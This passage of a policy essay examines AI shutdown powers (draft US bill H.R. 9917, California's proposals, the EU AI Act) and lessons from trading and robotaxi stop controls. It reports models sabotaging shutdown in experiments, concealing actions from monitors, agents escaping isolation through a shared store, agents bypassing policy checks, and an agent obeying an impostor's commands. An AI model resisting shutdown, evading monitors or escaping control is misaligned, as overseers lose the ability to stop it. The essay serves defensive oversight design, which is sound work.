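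The draft also directs the Secretary to consider requiring graduated measures for when evidence points to a credible risk of an incident. The first is throttling. The developer could limit the rate of inference, the number of users or the computing power available to the model, provided that its gateway and scheduling software can apply new limits while the service runs. Throttling gives staff more time to respond when harm accumulates. If a faulty refund agent is slowed from 1,000 payments an hour to 100, staff have ten times as long to respond before the same amount of money is lost. Throttling does much less to prevent harm from a single dangerous answer.

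A developer can easily disable a capability that comes from a tool, such as web browsing or code execution, by removing the tool from the agent program's list. Skill at finding software flaws can't simply be switched off, because it is in the model's weights, mixed with ordinary programming skill. The practical substitutes are to put a filter around the model or train it further, and both take time to develop if they aren't ready when the order arrives.

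The remaining measures are suspension, shutdown, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The draft does not explain how suspension differs from shutdown, but a suspended service presumably keeps its settings and unfinished tasks so that it can resume. Moving customers to an earlier version works only if the developer has kept that version available with enough capacity and the customers have tested their own software on it.

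The binding rule is due within 90 days of enactment, but CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Developers could therefore have to maintain the capability three months before there is any official guidance on how to build it. The draft itself does not require them to rehearse a shutdown, though the rule could.

### What would trigger an order

The emergency power is narrower than the graduated framework. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

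- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

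Only the second requires harm, so an order could come before anyone was hurt, but not before the system had misbehaved. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says it would let the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The draft uses that phrase for the graduated framework, not for the power to issue orders.

Two of the triggers that don't require harm are very broad. A coding agent that deletes an embarrassing line from its own log has concealed an action from a monitor. Claude's vending business gave discounts to anyone who asked, and might have been pursuing the unintended goal of pleasing customers. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so neither case should lead to a shutdown. But each would arguably be a covered incident, which the developer would have to report within 15 days of learning of it.

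The June withdrawal, by contrast, would probably not qualify. Fable 5 found software flaws because researchers prompted it to, and none of the four triggers clearly covers a successful jailbreak. The bill would leave export controls in place, so a future administration could use them again in the way the sponsors criticise.

It is also unclear whether the draft covers a model's escape from testing. Covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the draft defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment. A model that has escaped is arguably no longer in such an environment. Given the incident that preceded the bill, a sentence clarifying this would be worth adding.

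### What happens after an order

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the signals recorded as the system ran, as soon as practicable. The shutdown procedure must therefore not wipe servers that hold the only evidence, and automatic deletion has to stop when the model does. How long the developer keeps logs before an order also matters, because if it kept them for only a week, much of the record could be gone before the 15-day deadline for reporting the incident. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

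The company must also tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. An email to the retailer would probably satisfy this requirement. A better design would also return a distinct error code to the refund agent, so that it could distinguish a government shutdown from an ordinary outage and stop retrying.

Finally, the company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. As with the retailer's stop, the best proof would come from outside the company, in the records of the cloud companies that own the servers.

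A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is treated as refused if there is no reply. A model could therefore be offline for a week before its developer's request is refused, possibly without explanation. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The retailer whose refund agent has stopped working has no right of appeal under the draft. The draft also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, although the June case suggests that restarting a model can take far longer than stopping it.

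Violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day under the emergency provisions. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would quickly ruin it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same penalty is about 15% of daily revenue, and the threat of a court order, which the Attorney General could seek, might matter more. The exception for violations caused by technical defects looks too generous. It applies if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a kill switch that failed during an emergency because of a software bug.

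### The bill's prospects and its rivals

H.R. 9917 has not passed the House and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next, friendlier Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Those numbers are enough to pass a bill in the House but well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto, so the bill would need substantial Republican support if the president opposed it.

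It also competes with two other federal proposals, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Emergency Button Act, neither of which is law. On 19 November Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of a third, the SAFE AI Act. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the outline combines safety frameworks and incident reporting with a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs wants the Act to set a minimum that states may exceed. An updated FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security and penalise companies over near misses as well as actual harm.

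### California's second attempt

California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which included halting training. The requirement applied only to models the developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, citing the risk to innovation and the danger that smaller models, which the bill exempted, might also pose.

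Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026 with an executive order that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a possible emergency shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The panel consisted of Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists its main proposals: state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's life, verified containment protocols, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

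The containment protocols are more concrete than anything in H.R. 9917. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan describes them as plans drawn up with cloud providers to stop training runs, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would test the plans regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy its components to other servers. The developer would be the first responsible for containing a problem, and the state would step in only if the danger was grave and the developer could not or would not act.

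| | H.R. 9917 (draft) | California report |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may order a stop | After a covered incident | In a grave emergency, if the developer fails to act |
| Check that the stop works | Government audit after an order | Regular independent tests in advance |
| During an appeal | Order stands while the Secretary reconsiders | Order stands while courts consider the appeal |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks |

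Testing in advance is the more important difference, because a drill can find a forgotten copy of the model before a shutdown order is issued. An audit after the order can establish that the stop failed, but by then the failure may already have done damage.

The report would also let the state limit how far companies use AI to develop further AI. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap the computing power a company devotes to this work. Such a cap resembles the throttling in H.R. 9917 but applies inside the laboratory, before there are any customers. Enforcing it would require companies to label their computing jobs by purpose and someone to check the labels.

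These remain recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, according to the news organisation CalMatters. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks California can act sooner than Congress because the governor and legislature broadly agree and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. He considers a court challenge the bigger risk.

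### The European Commission's power over models

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

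Article 93 suits a considered regulatory decision better than an emergency. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" and make the provider's commitments binding. The article sets no deadline for stopping a model and lists no technical capabilities that a provider must have ready. A provider ordered to withdraw a model from the EU would have to distinguish European users from everyone else, or withdraw the model worldwide, as Anthropic did.

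### Arguments over the emergency power

The sponsors of H.R. 9917 point out that no federal statute requires the developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. Their announcement cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement, though this shows support for the principle, not for any particular threshold or procedure. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let cars go fast, and expects developers that can control their agents to release products sooner and win customers. That is plausible for cautious buyers such as banks, but it weakens the case for a legal requirement, since developers would have reason to build the controls anyway.

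Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it dangerously unclear who would decide on a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The June order supports this concern, because one letter that gave no specifics cut off hundreds of millions of people from a product. A government could use the same power to punish a company it disliked, or merely hint at an order to win concessions.

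H.R. 9917 would add some protection against abuse, including a list of what can trigger an order, a report to Congress and court review. But the department that issued the order would also hear the first appeal, and non-public information submitted by companies would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments if the process is statutory, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The bill comes closer to that standard than the June order did, and would come closer still if it required the government to give the company written reasons.

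Clearer triggers would limit discretion, but they are hard to write. Bureau of AI observes that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment rather than measurement. Companies' own policies offer little guidance. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Deaths can be counted, but a shutdown triggered by the tenth death comes late. Legislators who want to act earlier have to accept weaker evidence and a higher risk of error, which makes a quick appeal and a planned restart more important.

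Another objection is that a kill switch could give false reassurance. Newsom's 2024 veto message warned that regulating only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. The same concern applies to the largest models, because a company could pass an inspection of its shutdown procedure while its model remained dangerous in ways nobody would notice in time. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, supports the bill partly because models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. That evidence is a good reason to require a kill switch, but such models might also defeat it. California's proposal for independent tests answers this objection better than only requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability.

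A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the model. The draft of H.R. 9917 lists a move to backup systems among the graduated measures and directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. But both provisions concern the general rule, and an emergency order would be subject only to the broad requirement of proportionality. The refund agent's customers can wait for a human, but a hospital using the same model to sort urgent messages might need its fallback within minutes.

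### Copies that no order can reach

All these powers work best when the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. If it publishes them, anyone can download a copy and run it without the developer's permission or knowledge. An order can stop the developer's own service and perhaps further downloads, but people can keep running the copies they already have. The same applies to stolen weights.

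The proposals mostly do not address copies of a model that are outside the developer's control. SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. H.R. 9917 tells the Secretary to consider how developers release weights when deciding whom to cover, but the capabilities it requires would not affect a copy running on someone else's machine. According to Al Bayan, the California report concedes that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. RAND adds that users can modify open models with little oversight, so the authorities may not know that a dangerous version exists.

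This limits what a shutdown order can achieve, even against a closed model. Kimi K2.7, one of the systems that reproduced Fable 5's findings in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Withdrawing Fable 5 could not remove an ability that people could get elsewhere. An order makes more difference when the model can do something that no freely available model can.

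Governments could also direct shutdown orders at data centres, which are the subject of an amendment proposed in Britain. Such an order could stop any developer's model, including an open-weight copy, if the data centre's operator could identify the customer running it. Operators often rent out machines without seeing what runs on them, and an operator that could not identify the right machines would have to switch off many customers to stop one. The order would also not reach copies on privately owned hardware or in countries whose governments did not cooperate. A government can count on stopping an open-weight model only before the developer releases the weights.

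## Stop controls already used in trading and driverless vehicles

Most powers to shut down a frontier model are still proposals, so there is little experience of using them. But trading firms and robotaxi companies have worked for years under binding stop requirements, which come from financial and vehicle regulation rather than general AI laws.

### Cancelling orders in the EU

In algorithmic trading, software decides when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. It sends orders to a trading venue such as a stock exchange. An order is an offer that may wait at the venue until another party accepts it, and the firm can withdraw it until then. Once someone accepts, the order has executed and the firm has bought or sold the shares.

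Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), headed *Kill functionality*, requires these firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, at every venue they connect to. This covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. They need this information to cancel one faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling all the others.

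The rule is much more precise than the AI Act's Article 14, because it specifies what to stop, the scope of the stop and the speed. When firms asked whether they needed a single button for all their systems, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that they did not. A firm may combine switches and procedures to suit its systems, as long as one decision immediately withdraws all its orders or any subset of them. ESMA also suggests gradual procedures, to limit the risk of disorderly markets. If one firm has placed most of the offers to buy a share, anyone who needs to sell will get a worse price when those offers disappear.

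CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for a trading program, describes a screen built for this rule. A user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can narrow the request, for example by limiting it to sell orders. The program then asks for confirmation, which takes a second or two but guards against cancelling the wrong orders.

Cancellation often comes too late, because many orders execute within a fraction of a second. Article 15 of the same regulation therefore requires automatic checks before an order leaves the firm. The software must block orders that are too large or priced too far from the market, and it must cap the number of messages the firm sends. It must also have a throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Only a designated member of staff may then turn the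 system back on.

The venue has its own controls under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*. It must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations:

- the member asks, because a technical fault prevents it from deleting them itself;
- the order book contains erroneous duplicates;
- the venue or a regulator has suspended the member.

The text published by Better Regulation, a legal database, also requires venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second and to be able to suspend a member's access. Suspension prevents new orders, which cancelling old ones does not, and it still works when the trading firm's own systems have failed.

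This applies whether an algorithm follows fixed rules or uses machine learning. The AI Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not algorithmic trading. Financial law has required trading algorithms to have a kill function for years, while the AI Act's stop requirement for credit scoring does not yet apply.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The main US rule, Rule 15c3-5, took effect in 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

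Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, was subject to this rule when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, reconstructs the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to trading venues. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, where it no longer stopped Power Peg, and did not retest the function.

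In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at retail investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and no one checked the work. On the eighth server, the flag still started Power Peg.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

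Over the next 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders to the market, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one of the firm's internal accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, which at the average rate would have passed $2 million in about a second.

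Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg as well, because the older version contained the defect. Rolling back software is safe only if the earlier version is safe to run.

Knight's staff could have disconnected its router, SMARS, without first diagnosing the fault. But the firm had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and the SEC concluded that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when profits or losses exceeded a limit, but the firm had not extended this control to the router.

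Knight had also reviewed its controls, as the rule required. The initial review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but did not certify that its controls complied. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that weakness but did not look more broadly at how it prevented erroneous orders.

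Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which suggests that the rule is valuable mainly for the controls it makes firms build rather than for the fines.

### Why cancelling orders would not have saved Knight

A kill function like the one in Article 12 would have cancelled any Knight orders still waiting at the exchanges. But the router would have sent more a moment later, so Knight also had to block new orders. Neither measure would have reversed the 4 million completed trades.

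When the router stopped, Knight held a net $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was short by $3.15 billion in another 74, having sold shares it did not own and would later have to buy. The other party to each trade was entitled to hold Knight to it. EU law allows venues to cancel completed trades in exceptional cases, but a firm cannot rely on that.

Getting out of such a position is expensive because the faulty trading has already moved the price. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Suppose a firm's mistaken buying pushes a share from $10 to $11, at an average cost of $10.50. Once the buying ends, the price falls back to $10, and the firm loses 50 cents per share even if its own selling doesn't push the price lower. Knight's loss was about 7% of its total position.

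Stopping quickly would still have helped a great deal, because five minutes of trading builds a much smaller position than 45. But an emergency plan for trading also has to cover who will sell the unwanted shares, with what money and on which systems.

### How a driverless car brings itself to a stop

Stopping a car travelling at 100 km/h is harder than withdrawing a trading order. Engineers design driverless cars to reach a minimal risk condition when they cannot or should not continue a trip. This is a safe state in which the car is stable and stopped, which reduces the risk of a crash. Reaching it is similar to a category 1 stop on a machine, because the car needs its steering, brakes and sensors until it is standing still.

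Before a manufacturer can put driverless cars on the road, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to explain how the cars will come to a complete, controlled stop after a dangerous failure. Where practicable, a car should move out of the active lanes first. Either the car or remote staff may start the manoeuvre. Manufacturers must monitor the communication link continuously, use a redundant network, and describe what the car does if the link fails. A car that needed a remote command to stop safely would be dangerous once it lost its signal.

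Emergency workers have also gained some control. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer their calls within 30 seconds, and remote staff must be able to immobilise a car or move it as the emergency worker directs. Officials can also send an electronic message that closes an area, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid it. This is an unusually specific limit on propagation delay, but it covers only issuing the instruction, and a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave.

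Each car also needs a data recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only and retrievable with a commercially available tool, and the manufacturer has to preserve it for three years.

### When pulling over was the wrong stop

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

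A damaged car should normally pull out of traffic, and California's rules still favour this. But with a person under the car, the safe state was to stay where it was. The stopping procedure was reasonable, but the software applied it after misidentifying the situation. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect three weeks after the collision, as reported in The Truth About Cars' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits*. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging, but Cruise said it had. Even today, the required data recorder would not necessarily settle such a dispute, because its 30-second minimum covers the time before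 a collision and the dragging came after the first impact. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Stalled fleets

A single driverless car that stops in a lane is a nuisance, but many stopping at once can block streets that ambulances and fire engines need. In June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped around San Francisco after losing contact with a company server.

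Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that is now the largest US robotaxi operator, had a similar problem during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut disabled lights across much of the city, and staff could not keep up with the surge of requests, so cars waited in the road for a reply.

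Each car was behaving cautiously, and a single stalled car would have received an answer quickly. The designers' error was to let one event cause so many cars to seek answers from the same small group of people. Testing the stop on one car at a time will not reveal this problem. California now requires companies to report quarterly how often their driverless cars become immobilised.

### Closing the freeways to Waymo

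California's DMV can restrict a fleet without grounding it. Every permit specifies an operational design domain, the conditions the manufacturer has designed its cars to drive in, such as certain areas, road types and weather. The manufacturer must certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside this domain. The DMV can shrink the domain, reduce the number of cars or their hours, or require a human test driver on board. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, the restriction takes effect immediately. The manufacturer can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

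The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026, after months of trouble on freeways. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars had driven between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving, according to the recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo explained that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

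Despite the fixes, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Rides on city streets continued.

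Waymo could limit this stop to one operating condition because that condition already existed in its software. The cars' maps distinguish freeways from other roads, and Waymo owns the cars and knows which software each one runs. Anthropic had no such existing condition for nationality in June. In a separate recall, Waymo also tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy, and every affected car had the update by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026).

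A narrow stop also keeps any benefits the system provides elsewhere. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If that figure is roughly right, taking its cars off city streets as well could have led to more injuries, as passengers switched to cars with human drivers.

The case is less encouraging about restarts, because Waymo had paused, applied a fix and resumed, and the same kind of incident happened again. This time, before its cars return, the company must show the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That is more than the draft of H.R. 9917 would require, but the DMV has not published a test that the cars must pass. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV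 Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that California's rules also don't define "unreasonable risk", the standard for granting and revoking permits.

### What carries over to AI agents

The checks that run before a trade would also suit an AI agent. A retailer could cap each refund its agent pays and the total it pays in an hour, using software that the model cannot change. The cap on the total matters more because it catches a series of payments that each look reasonable. A similar cap on discounts would have limited the losses of Claude's vending business. Knight's experience suggests that the cap has to block the next payment automatically, because a limit shown only on a dashboard depends on someone seeing it, knowing what it means and acting in time.

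The rule that every order must be traceable to an algorithm and a person could also be applied to agents. If each refund carried an identifier for the agent and the task that produced it, the payment company could hold one faulty agent's refunds and let the rest through.

Restricting an agent to certain conditions works when software can recognise them. Software can identify a freeway from a map. Similarly, the retailer could easily bar its agent from refunds above €100 or from orders sent abroad, because the order record contains both facts. It would struggle to bar the agent from cases in which a customer is lying, because lies are not marked anywhere.

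Of these controls, cancellation is the hardest to apply to AI agents. A trading firm can send a standard cancel message to a venue, which replies that it has withdrawn the order or that the order has already executed. The firm may use many venues, but they all handle orders, and the firm only has to contact one venue about each order. The refund agent might have queued a payment, changed a stock record, booked a courier and emailed the customer. The payment company and the courier have different cancellation procedures, the stock record needs a correction, and the email can't be reliably recalled. Someone has to build and test a way to handle each of these. Perez makes the general point that when many parties share control of an agent, stopping it at one point may leave activity running elsewhere.

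An agent also has no equivalent of the trading venue, an outside party that handles every order and can cancel orders when the firm's own systems fail. The payment company could do this for refunds but not for emails. A policy enforcement point, which checks all of an agent's tool calls, would cover more, but the retailer would normally run it, so it might fail along with the retailer's other systems.

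Knight and Waymo operated the systems they needed to stop, but organisations that buy AI from a vendor often don't. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, point out that the power to take a bank's AI system offline often belongs to its vendor, and that older software contracts typically give the bank no such right. Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks. In the company's survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% named either kill-switch protocols or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. Supervisors have given banks little specific help so far. When the US banking regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI.

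## Where a stop can act and what it leaves running

A bank that has no right to switch off its vendor's AI may still control the credentials that let the AI into customer accounts. Perez lists six sites at which someone can halt an agent, and different firms usually control them. For the refund agent, they look like this:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What halts | What continues | Evidence at risk |
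|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | AI company | New requests from the model | Calls the agent program has already received | The unfinished response |
| Interfaces to tools | Retailer | Calls to the blocked tool | Other tools, and work already in another firm's queue | The blocked attempts, unless something logs them |
| The agent program's server | Retailer or cloud company | The copies of the program on that server | Copies elsewhere, the model, queued payments | The list of unfinished steps, and logs not yet sent |
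| The model's servers | AI company | The model, for every customer who relies on those servers | Agent programs, with calls already issued | Requests the servers were processing |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator, in current proposals | All work on those chips | Everything on other hardware | The contents of the chips' memory |
| The power supply | Data centre or utility | All equipment on that supply | Equipment elsewhere, and everything already sent | Anything not yet saved; logs may be corrupt |

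When the AI company cuts off the model, the agent program may still be carrying out requests it received a moment earlier. Developers often configure agent programs to switch to a second company's model when the first stops responding, so cutting off a model may only change which model runs the agent.

Blocking a tool has a similar weakness. An agent that can no longer reach the payment service may keep trying, or find another way to complete the task, such as issuing store credit. So the retailer has to block every tool that can spend money, even if only one has caused a problem.

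If an operator kills the agent program, the software that manages the servers will usually restart it, because an unexpected exit normally means a crash. To prevent this, the operator has to set the number of copies to zero first. Killing the program can also destroy the only list of steps it had started but not finished, which staff will need for the clean-up.

A stop built into the processors is still a proposal. Export controls restrict who may acquire advanced chips, but not what the chips run afterwards. Perez cites designs in which a chip would stop working unless its maker or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. Under such a lease, the system halts if nobody acts, whereas an ordinary stop command works only if somebody sends it and it arrives.

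Cutting the power may not stop an AI system, because data centres have batteries and generators, and a cloud service may move the work to another building.

None of the laws in force that Perez examined covers the agent program's server, the processors or the power supply. Perez's list also omits a place where a stop could act, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July showed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, which they should have been able to read but not change. Closing that channel would have left each agent running but unable to coordinate with the others.

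### Why the stop belongs outside the model

A model only produces text, so a plan to avoid shutdown has no effect unless the agent program carries it out. An operator can therefore stop an agent by limiting what ordinary software can do, whatever the model produces.

Telling the model to stop is less reliable. Perez cites experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and should outrank anything a user types. The scenarios were artificial, and newer models have replaced those tested. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resistance was about 16%, which is still far too high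 for an emergency stop.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) examined signals that a server sends to ask visiting agents to leave, slow down or take care. Compliance depended strongly on the model and was weaker when an agent was already in the middle of a task. Such signals may reduce unwanted visits, but the study recommends stopping a running agent by killing its process and revoking its credentials.

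Agents can also obey commands they should refuse. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Software outside the agent should therefore verify who sent a stop command and whether that person has the authority to stop that particular system.

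Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, distinguish voluntary from enforced compliance. When compliance is voluntary, the agent itself calls the software that checks its actions, so it can skip the call. Enforced compliance blocks any action that hasn't passed the check. They admit that this assumes the agent can't bypass the check, and that an agent able to write and run code might do so by contacting a service directly.

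The retailer can make that assumption much safer with a gateway, a server that runs the policy enforcement point and handles every tool call. Only the gateway should hold the key to the payment service, and the network should let nothing else reach that service. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents that manage computer infrastructure, explains why the agent should not hold such keys itself. Checking a caller's identity shows who sent a request, but not whether anyone approved it, so if an attacker takes over an agent that has its own key, the harmful requests will look genuine.

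Surapani and colleagues compare six places for such checks, ranging from software beside the model to the service that finally performs the action. Software near the model has access to more of the task but is easier to bypass, while the final service is hard to bypass but may receive only a valid credential. This tradeoff matters when judging whether a single refund is legitimate. It matters less for a full stop, which has to refuse every call and needs no context, so that check should sit as close as possible to the service that moves the money.

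A static key, a credential that works until someone replaces it, usually has to be revoked by hand. If all the retailer's agents share one, staff can't cut off a single faulty agent without cutting off the rest. Short-lived credentials, issued separately to each agent, avoid both problems.

### How many calls get through

Suppose the retailer runs 300 refund agents. Each handles one case a minute and makes four tool calls per case: it looks up the order, pays the refund, updates the order record and sends the email. Together they make 1,200 calls a minute, or 20 a second. Each refund is €60, so the agents pay out €18,000 a minute.

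The number of calls that get through after a stop is the call rate multiplied by the time the stop takes to reach the agents. At 20 calls per second and a delay of 30 seconds, 600 calls get through, including 150 refunds worth €9,000.

This assumes that the agent programs obey the command. If a faulty program ignores it and the retailer has no other block in place, the payments continue until the credentials expire. Many services check credentials offline, by verifying the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is quick, but it doesn't detect revoked credentials.

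In the worst case, where every agent renewed its credential just before the stop, credentials that last 15 minutes would let through 20 × 900 = 18,000 calls, including 4,500 refunds worth €270,000. If the agents renew at staggered times and only on expiry, the average credential has seven and a half minutes left, and about 9,000 calls get through. A payment service whose clock runs two minutes slow would accept expired credentials for two minutes longer, letting through as many as 2,400 more calls if it handled all the traffic.

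The retailer can shorten the wait in several ways. The figures below assume that the issuer stops renewing credentials, or the central service starts refusing calls, as soon as the operator gives the order. The last row also assumes that half a second passes between a check and the action it permits.

| Design | Longest wait | Calls that get through | Refunds paid | Cost in normal running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
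| 15-minute credentials, checked offline | 900 s | 18,000 | €270,000 | One renewal every 3 seconds |
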